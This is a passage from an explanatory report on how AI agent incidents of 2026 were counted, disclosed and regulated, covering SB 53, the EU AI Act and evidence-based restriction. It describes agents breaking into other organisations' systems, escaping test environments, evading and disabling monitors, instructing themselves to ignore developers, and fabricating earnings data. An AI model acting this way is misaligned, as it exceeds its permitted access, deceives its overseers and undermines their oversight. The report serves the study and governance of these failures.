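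Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, found still more within days of starting to look. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the company identified 55 sites from which OpenAI's agents had accessed data between March and 20 September, including sites belonging to the FBI and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data was already public, but the company also found attempts to create accounts and locate exposed configuration files. Much of this evidence had been available for months, so the sudden run of discoveries came mostly because people had started to examine it.

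### How the count grew

OpenAI was also searching its own records. By 30 July, it had found that agents had accessed accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). On 16 September, it published six more reports of misbehaviour and a framework for future disclosures (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). In one case, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, failed to get the information it needed and made up earnings data instead. In another, an unreleased model wrote itself notes that included directions to ignore the developer's messages.

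Ten days later, the reported scale was far larger. Axios's *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, a figure from unnamed sources who expected it to grow. By then, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had notified more than 100 outside organisations by 26 September.

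| Made public in 2026 | Source of the count | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | 1 | Intrusion at Hugging Face |
| By 30 July | OpenAI | 4 | Other services on which agents accessed accounts |
| 4 September | Nightingale Collective | About 18,000 | Agents' posts on DSEwiki and other sites |
| 16 September | OpenAI | 6 | Reports describing misbehaviour |
| 26 September | Sources who spoke to Axios | Tens of thousands | Episodes under review at OpenAI and Anthropic |
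| 28 September | Asymmetric Security | 55 | Websites from which agents accessed data |
| By 2 October | OpenAI | More than 100 | Organisations notified |

These figures don't form a series, because they count different things. On one chart, failures would appear to fall from 18,000 to six in 12 days and then rise to tens of thousands ten days later. The 18,000 are posts that came from one kind of behaviour on a handful of websites, whereas the six are OpenAI reports, one of which covers 27 affected notes that the model wrote to itself. Some events may also be counted in several rows, because an organisation that OpenAI notified may own one of the 55 websites.

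The largest figure is also the most loosely defined. Mills describes the episodes as steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting round a restriction or trying to avoid a monitor. The total includes unsuccessful attempts and some tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, so few would count as incidents under the OECD's definition. Some would be hazards, and others are test results.

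The companies also run an enormous number of tests. A developer that does 500,000 runs and flags 4% of them would have 20,000 episodes to review. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 records that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments. The model could not complete its task there without escaping, so the percentage doesn't apply to ordinary work. The tens of thousands don't give a failure rate either, because nobody has published how many runs the companies searched.

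Even a careful count of failures depends on what the agents were allowed to do. The AI Security Institute counted 19 events in its July evaluation, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, but later acknowledged that it had not explicitly told them how they could use it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that the companies involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Stricter instructions might have prevented some of the 19 events, and looser limits would have made others acceptable.

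Published lists can reflect a company's openness more than its models' behaviour. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR included only cases that the companies had described in enough detail, so these counts don't show whose models misbehave more often. METR also found more than 100 cases of models cheating in its own evaluations, but listed only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

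### What a search does to the numbers

The number of recorded failures depends on how thoroughly people look for them. The refund agent misdirected 320 refunds in a quarter, and staff recorded 40 of them. If auditors then compared every payment with the bank's records and found 300 misdirected refunds, including the original 40, the recorded total would be 7.5 times as high, even though the agent had made no more mistakes.

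To find out whether the agent is getting worse, the retailer has to date each failure by when it happened, not when somebody found it, and search earlier records just as thoroughly. If it audits the previous quarter in the same way and finds 290 wrong payments among the same number of refunds, the failure rate has barely changed. Without that second audit, it would be comparing 300 with the 40 or so that staff happened to notice in the earlier quarter.

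The cases of 2026 look much less like a sudden outbreak when they are dated by when they happened. Nearly all became public between July and early October, but the earliest case in OpenAI's six reports dates from October 2025. OpenAI says in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it observed the behaviour in these reports during the preceding six months. If both dates are right, OpenAI noticed the earliest case at least four months after it happened.

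Agents may still have become more prone to such behaviour over the year, and OpenAI has published some evidence of this. After the Hugging Face incident, its researchers searched the records of a training run that helped produce the main model involved. They found that agents increasingly communicated without authorisation and probed parts of the system they were not meant to touch. Because the search covered earlier and later stages of the same run, this rise is much better evidence than the rise in public disclosures. But the researchers had used what they learned from the incident to improve the monitor, so it may have been better at recognising the forms the behaviour took late in training than any earlier forms.

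A low count can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose two companies' agents do the same amount of work. The first company checks a random 1% of its logs and finds two failures, while the second checks all of its logs and finds 40. The best estimate for the first company is 200 failures, although with so few cases the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 720. The first company probably has the less reliable agent, even though the second reported 20 times as many failures. A regulator who compared only the reported counts would penalise the second company for checking more of its logs, which would give both companies a reason to check fewer.

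A company that searches more records can still miss incidents in them. Anthropic's first review covered 141,000 transcripts, so many that the company used an AI agent to search them. The search found the three incidents that Anthropic announced in July. In August, while preparing files for METR, the company found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that this incident happened in January, three months before the earliest of the other three. The search had found at most three-quarters of the incidents, which its results alone could not have shown.

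A second, independent search can give a rough estimate of how many failures have not been found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a developer's software finds 60 failures in a set of logs, and outside reviewers who don't know the results find 40, of which 20 are on the developer's list. The software found half of the failures the reviewers found, so it probably found about half of all failures, which suggests a total of around 120. The two searches found 80 different failures between them, leaving about 40 that neither found. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious failures, which is likely when they use similar AI models as graders.

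OpenAI's own search was far from complete in early October. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company was analysing roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and had said the work could take months. Constantin's *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (2026) reports that one of the company's discoveries in September was that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Users' data can therefore be at risk even when the failure happens outside the product they are using.

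As of 2 October, the Hugging Face case was still the most severe that OpenAI had identified. This is mildly reassuring, because the company had been searching for more than two months. But a severe intrusion is more likely than a minor one to be discovered early, since the victim has a strong reason to investigate. An equally serious case could remain hidden if its victim never noticed, like two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases. OpenAI also decides for itself how severe each case is and which to examine first.

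### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers could check those decisions if they had enough access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, but it set the terms of the review and limited it to the period from 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warning signs in May and June, as well as the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers could not study why the company had taken so long to notice what the agents were doing.

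Within those limits, the reviewers had good access. They could talk to staff and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. From the transcripts, they concluded that the agents already had a way to generate the test answers and that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Most news coverage had described it as an attempt to find the answers. A developer that accepted that explanation might hide the answers better but leave the incentive to trick the scorer in place.

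Both companies agreed to broader arrangements in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two organisations that study how models work internally, the nonprofit Transluce and the company Goodfire.

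| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, focused on one week, and conversations with staff | A 91-page report |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Four organisations at OpenAI, from November | A scope agreed with each organisation | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

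Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so the terms for METR are not its general policy. At OpenAI, what an assessor can find depends heavily on the scope of each agreement. An assessor who could examine only finished models, for example, would not see agents posting on a wiki during training. Delays also matter. Some models are in use for only about six months, so a report that appears two months late may reach customers after a third of that time has passed.

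Given closer access to OpenAI, METR reported in October that it had found gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal agents. Such a finding is valuable even if it reveals no new incidents, because it helps outsiders judge how far to trust a low incident count.

Six people reading 100 transcripts a day each would need 235 working days to read the 141,000 in Anthropic's first review. They could instead read a random sample of 3,000 from those that the company's software had marked as clean. If they found no failures, the rule of three would suggest that fewer than one in 1,000 of the transcripts marked as clean contained one. At that rate, there could still be up to about 140 failures among 141,000 transcripts. A random sample is therefore a good check on common failures, but finding rare ones requires searching where they are most likely, such as in transcripts where an agent had internet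 access.

Embedded evaluators also depend on the records a company keeps, which may not include what happened on someone else's website. The Nightingale Collective could investigate the wiki because its software had preserved the deleted pages and some agents had picked names that pointed to OpenAI. Other site owners may have deleted similar posts without keeping a copy or knowing whom to contact. Developers could make such cases easier to report by having their agents identify themselves to the sites they visit and by giving site owners an address for complaints.

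## What must developers report, and what has reporting produced?

Most of what the public learned in 2026 about agents breaking into other systems came from voluntary announcements, journalists and outside researchers. California, the EU and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report some failures to a government. But the laws cover fewer failures than one might expect, and California keeps individual reports confidential.

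### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier developers. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) describes these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The retailer has no duties under the law because it only uses another company's model.

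A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and the legal database Counsel Stack set out four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
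- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without anyone being hurt or any property damaged.

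The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that does not search its records has nothing to report. In August 2026, Anthropic found an intrusion that one of its models had carried out in January. If SB 53 had covered the intrusion, Anthropic could have reported it about seven months after it happened and still met the deadline.

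A report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports, but OES has to review only those from developers. All the reports are exempt from California's public-records law, according to the statute's reporting section on Counsel Stack, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information. It must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because so few companies train models of this size, officials may also have to omit a lot to keep a developer anonymous.

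The state receives some information before anything goes wrong. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, large developers must send the agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are confidential too.

### Three failures and the definition

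Suppose a chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a medicine and he dies. The developer would have to report the death only if it resulted from a "loss of control", which is an odd description of a mistaken answer. The other grounds for reporting would not apply, because nobody stole the model, the chatbot did not deceive its developer, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. If the same error killed 60 people in separate conversations, the developer could argue that these were 60 incidents, each below the threshold.

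"Loss of control" fits the deletion of PocketOS's database better, because the agent did something drastic that nobody had asked for. But nobody was injured, so the developer had no duty to report it. If an agent deleted a hospital's records and a patient died as a result, the developer might have to report it, provided it found out. SB 53 does not require the hospital or its hosting company to tell the developer.

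The Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test, also injured nobody, and nothing suggests it caused close to $1 billion in damage. It could therefore qualify only as deception. An agent that hides its activity from a monitor might meet part of that definition, but the developer would also have to conclude that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's whistleblower provisions, as FindLaw reproduces them, exclude deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

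*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that California's disclosure rules did not cover the intrusion. OpenAI made it public anyway.

### The EU and New York

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly. The definition covers any incident in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act imposes separate duties on two groups of companies.

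Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to a national authority. They must report once they establish that their system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, a general-purpose chatbot that answers a medical question would not normally count as high-risk.

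Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

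The table applies the California and EU definitions to the three failures, based on a plain reading of the rules. No court has ruled on these questions.

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU rules for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong medical answer leads to a death | Probably no report | Probably a report |
| An agent deletes a company's database and nobody is hurt | No report | A report only if the loss is serious harm to property |
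| A model in testing breaks into another company | A report only for deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Disputed, because the Act exempts research |

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53, so New York is likely to receive earlier reports of much the same events.

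The penalties differ much more than the deadlines. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual sales. For a company with annual sales of $30 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $900 million.

### What the first year produced

OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face intrusion, it asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. According to Constantin, OpenAI proposed a narrow definition covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face intrusion but probably not the thousands of posts on the German wiki, which revealed none of the wiki's confidential information. It would probably also exclude the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, because those don't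 belong to another organisation.

In September, OpenAI also set its own rules for disclosing misalignment. Its first reports include the case of the model that invented earnings data. That model is not known to have injured anyone, so SB 53 would cover the case only if it met the law's test for deception. Voluntary rules can therefore produce information that the law does not require. But OpenAI decides which cases qualify and can change the rules.

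SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes some of their own promises binding. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges OpenAI broke the law at least three times. In May, OpenAI published a framework that committed it to assigning each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The watchdog found no such tiers for the next three major releases. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied, and that it still managed the most serious risks under an older framework.

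On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). At least eight states had already sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, but those cases concern public use, not testing.

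The California Attorney General's Office also gives a new figure in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, writing that OpenAI "recently admitted" to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI does not dispute the figure in the statements that Barmann and the Associated Press quote. Without a list of the cases and a definition of losing control, though, outsiders can't tell how many affected anyone else, or how many OpenAI had already made public. If none injured anyone, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of them as a loss of control.

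Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" it knows about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. It also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. Anthropic's models broke into other companies during tests, which supports that point but doesn't address the charge that OpenAI withheld information.

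The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, asking among other things whether the intrusions had affected any organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the intrusions could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research.

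| Claim | Who makes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Undisputed |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | California, citing an admission by OpenAI | No court finding |
| OpenAI knowingly tested models without adequate safeguards and misled the public | California | Allegation in a lawsuit |
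| OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times | The Midas Project | Allegation, which OpenAI denies |
| OpenAI or Anthropic broke the EU's AI Act | Nobody has formally alleged this | The Commission is assessing their replies |

None of the disclosures in the table came from a mandatory report. California learned of the 80 cases by investigating, and the Commission learned of them by asking. Developers may have sent OES confidential reports about other events, but no official summary of them will be public before 2027.

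### The dispute over wider duties

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to collect evidence before deciding on stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, says governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 relies on developers to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while officials check the companies' claims. The report adds that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Its contributors know the field well, but some have since joined organisations with a stake in how AI is regulated. One now works at Anthropic, another works at OES, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

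The best argument for a wider duty to report is probably that it would provide early warnings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments need to hear about incidents in time to intervene before they escalate. Early warnings could also help other developers. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's July announcement, and might have found its cases weeks earlier if OpenAI had reported its first warning signs and the state had passed them on. When nobody is hurt, SB 53 doesn't require developers to report such signs or the state to pass them on.

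A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would drop the harm requirement for most incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm, including any loss of control of a model and any unauthorised access to its weights. All 80 cases in California's complaint might be reportable under the bill, depending on how regulators interpret "loss of control".

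Developers have reason to worry that candid reports will be used against them. California's complaint relies on what OpenAI told the state, and according to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites the company's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring. A rival could conclude that investigating less is safer. Confidentiality protects developers only a little, since SB 53 allows the attorney general to share incident reports with other agencies. But a wider legal duty to report would give companies less choice about what to disclose, so the more candid ones would be at less of a disadvantage.

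Trade secrets seem a weaker objection to SB 53 in its present form. xAI sued over another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The short, confidential incident description required by SB 53 reveals far less than a public account of a dataset. The objection would be more serious if the state demanded full logs, which investigators would need most but which may reveal how a developer trains its models.

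If developers have to report too much, officials could easily miss a serious case. If every episode of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing in September had to be reported, an official who spent half an hour on each of 20,000 reports would need about six years to read them all. Ziosi and colleagues list triage, or deciding which reports need attention first, among the choices California has to make early.

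A regulator could reduce the burden by asking for individual reports only on serious cases and totals for the rest. For the refund agent, a single line each quarter could list 320,000 refunds and 40 recorded errors. But a small retailer would still have to count its errors consistently, and a company that checked more carefully would again look worse.

SB 53 largely avoids burdening small firms because few of them can afford to train a frontier model. Legislators added a revenue threshold of $100 million to an earlier draft to protect start-ups, according to a California Assembly analysis, and the final law sets it at $500 million for the most demanding duties. It would be much harder to argue that a duty on everyone who deploys an agent spares small firms. Industry groups led by TechNet opposed a separate California bill on AI in critical infrastructure, but legislators seem to have resolved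 their main concern by removing the bill's incident-reporting system (California Assembly).

### How aviation encourages reports

Aviation had a similar problem with warnings that stayed inside one company. In 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

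The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names before adding a report to its public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

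An AI version could protect a developer that promptly reports an agent's failed attempt to leave a test, while leaving it liable if the agent breaks into another company. The body receiving the reports would ideally have no power to punish anyone. In California, OES receives the reports and the attorney general enforces the law, but the attorney general may also pass the reports on, so the separation is weaker than in aviation. Keeping reports anonymous would also be much harder. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the US, but a report about an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills could only have come from a few companies.

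SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report safety risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who noticed strange behaviour might not qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also points out that outside evaluators, who may be the first to see a failure in a test, get no protection from retaliation.

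Even a trusted reporting system cannot measure how often things go wrong, as NASA itself warns, because reporting is voluntary and some people are more likely to report than others. Aviation accident rates come instead from compulsory accident reports and separate records of hours flown. SB 53 makes some reports compulsory but does not require them to include the number of tasks or test runs in which an incident could have occurred. If California's first summary lists three incidents, readers will not know whether they occurred in a thousand runs or a billion.

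## When does limited evidence justify a restriction?

Regulators will often have to decide whether to restrict a system before anyone knows its failure rate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The trade-off is the same as in the debate over SB 53. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

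The dilemma comes mainly from developers' secrecy, which a law could reduce fairly quickly, and from the difficulty of predicting how a model will behave, which no law can remove. Bengio and colleagues deliberately recommend no policy, so they don't say how much evidence is enough to justify a restriction.

### A simple decision rule

One approach is to compare the average benefit of each use with the average harm. A regulator who follows it allows a system as long as:

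benefit per use > expected failure rate × harm per failure

Suppose 100 hospitals together use an agent to write 20,000 prescriptions a day. Each prescription it writes saves £1 of staff time, and each dangerous error does £1 million of harm. The agent breaks even if it makes one dangerous error per million prescriptions.

The expected failure rate is an average of the possible failure rates, weighted by how likely each one is. Calculating it requires a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each rate was before anyone used the system. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who knows nothing about the system, gives an expected rate of about 0.5/n after n uses without a failure. The rule of three gives 3/n because it calculates an upper bound instead of an average. If staff notice only a fraction d of failures, the expected rate becomes about 0.5/(n × d).

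| Uses with no recorded failure | Share of failures noticed | Expected failures per million uses | Expected harm per use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | All | 5 | £5 | Restrict |
| 3 million | All | 0.17 | £0.17 | Allow |
| 3 million | One in ten | 1.7 | £1.70 | Restrict |

If the hospitals notice every failure, the agent passes after 500,000 uses, or 25 days, without one. If they notice only one failure in ten, it needs 5 million uses, or 250 days, without a noticed failure. Better checking would therefore shorten the wait as much as wider use would, without exposing more patients.

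Passing doesn't show that the agent is safe. After 500,000 clean uses, the true failure rate could still be as high as six in a million. The agent passes anyway because the calculation uses the average of the possible rates, and the rate could also be far below one in a million. A regulator more worried about the bad case could use the upper bound instead, but would then have to wait for 3 million clean uses.

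### How the prior drives the answer

When there are few uses, the result depends mostly on the prior. After 100,000 clean uses, the Jeffreys prior gives an expected rate of five in a million. A prior that treats every possible rate as equally likely gives ten in a million. The developer might argue that an earlier version's 5 million clean uses should count in full, which would lower the Jeffreys estimate to about 0.1 in a million. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 100, and only the developer's is low enough to allow the agent. After 3 million clean uses, all three would be low enough.

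Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that conclusions from a record with few or no failures are very sensitive to the prior, meaning what was assumed about the failure rate before seeing the record. People often choose a prior because it is plausible or mathematically convenient, and it may contain claims that nobody has justified. They propose stating only what one can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000", and then searching all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable result.

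Zhao and colleagues mainly apply this to the probability that a driverless car's failure rate is below some limit, but the same idea works for the expected rate. Suppose the hospitals can justify only a certain level of confidence that the agent cannot make the dangerous error. If it can, they assume whichever failure rate would make the result worst. The table shows how many uses without a failure the agent would then need to pass, if staff notice every failure.

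| Confidence beforehand that the error cannot happen | Worst-case expected rate after n clean uses | Clean uses needed | Time at one hospital (200 uses a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1/n | 1.1 million | 15 years |
| 50% | 0.28/n | 280,000 | 4 years |
| 90% | 0.039/n | 39,000 | 6 months |
| 99% | 0.0037/n | 3,700 | 19 days |

If the starting confidence in an agent were zero, no number of clean uses would be enough, because a cautious assessor could always assume that the agent had been lucky. Raising the starting confidence from 10% to 99% shortens the wait from 15 years to 19 days, so a developer has much to gain from arguing for a high figure. A regulator should examine that figure at least as closely as the record of use.

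Good test results could hardly justify 99% confidence that a language model will never order a dangerous dose. But a simple program that enforces a dose limit might justify that much confidence about overdoses. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that engineers may be able to verify a simple safety system for a driverless car by conventional methods, even though they can't verify the driving software.

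### What the rule leaves out

The calculation treats one patient's death, valued at £1 million, as equal to a million people each losing £1, even though the hospital could repay the small losses and can't reverse a death. A regulator could allow for this by counting irreversible harm at several times its estimated cost, which would lower the acceptable failure rate by the same factor.

It also ignores the fact that the hospital saves the £1 while the patient suffers the error. If the hospital expects to pay only a tenth of the harm in compensation, its break-even rate is ten errors in a million uses, and it would adopt the agent after 50,000 clean uses instead of 500,000. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure. Companies may invest too little in preventing AI's harms because many of them fall on third parties and it is unclear how existing liability law applies.

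Withholding a useful system can also cause harm. Suppose doctors who write prescriptions themselves make the dangerous error twice in a million, and an agent's expected rate is 1.7 in a million. The agent's expected harm is £1.70 per use, so it fails if the only benefit counted is £1 of staff time. But it also avoids the £2 of expected harm from a doctor's prescription, which raises the benefit to £3. The agent then passes, and withdrawing it would lead to more errors. Restricting a chatbot could similarly make people less safe if they moved to one with weaker safeguards.

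Finally, the calculation assumes that the regulator must decide now, with the evidence available. Sometimes it is better to spend time or money finding out more.

### What more evidence is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if one saw the evidence first. Suppose the hospitals think there is an 80% chance that the agent never makes the dangerous error and a 20% chance that it makes it once in 100,000 uses. The expected rate is then two errors per million uses, so each use brings £2 of expected harm, against £1 of benefit. On these figures alone, the hospitals should reject the agent.

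A trial of 300,000 uses would take 15 days and have a 95% chance of exposing the error if the agent is capable of it. If the trial is clean, the hospitals could use the agent another 8 million times before the supplier retires the model. The expected value of that further use is about £5.7 million, allowing for the small chance that a faulty agent passes the trial. Paying pharmacists £5 to check each order during the trial would cost £1.5 million. Running the trial is therefore much better than rejecting the agent outright, which would gain nothing.

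A single hospital with 200 uses a day should decide differently, because the same trial would take it more than four years and the supplier would probably have retired the model long before then.

Waiting is most valuable when the harm is permanent and the restriction is temporary. A hospital that delays for a month can still adopt the agent afterwards, but if it deploys the agent immediately and a patient dies as a result, what it learns comes too late for that patient. The delay is useful only if evidence arrives in the meantime.

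### How a ban can stop the evidence

If the regulator bans the agent after 100,000 uses without a failure, the agent's expected failure rate will stay at five in a million for as long as nobody uses it. The ban would prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that could justify lifting it. Simulations and experience in other countries may help, but both may differ from use in these hospitals.

A less drastic restriction would let the agent draft prescriptions while a pharmacist approves each one. The 100 hospitals would need only 20 days to add 400,000 supervised uses and reach the 500,000 required. Mistakes the pharmacists caught would count as hazards instead of incidents, and the hospitals would probably notice more mistakes than before. But the pharmacists would have to stay alert. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that people who work with generative AI tend to accept its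 output too readily.

Limiting what an agent may do can also help. If the hospitals allowed it to prescribe only drugs for which an error does £100,000 of harm, its break-even rate would be ten in a million, and the 100,000 clean uses would be enough. But a good record with those drugs would be weak evidence about more dangerous ones.

Staged release limits the number of people exposed while evidence builds up. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this for driverless cars, with safe operation at each stage supporting a wider release. According to an earlier version, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), early operation can't show that a car is as safe as a good human driver, but it can give some confidence that accidents will be unlikely while few cars are on the road.

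Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 uses. It would still have a 90% chance of getting through its first 1,000 uses without one. If it did, and the hospitals then used it a million times before reviewing its record, they should expect about 100 errors. They could instead double the total use at each stage and stop after any stage in which they found an error. On average, about 1.5 errors would occur before they stopped if they noticed every error, or about 14 if they noticed one in ten.

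Patients in the first stages still face a risk that nobody has measured. A hospital therefore needs some other reason to think the agent is safe enough to start using, such as a dose limit or a pharmacist's approval. Staging also works poorly for harms that take months to appear, unless each stage lasts that long.

An expiry date can stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent by neglect. The regulator has to decide by a fixed day whether to renew the restriction or let it end. But if nobody has collected evidence in the meantime, the agent will go back into use no better understood than before. It would be better to order a supervised trial along with the restriction and set the expiry date shortly after the results are due. Permission to use an agent could also expire whenever the supplier changes the model.

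### Do demands for evidence cause delay?

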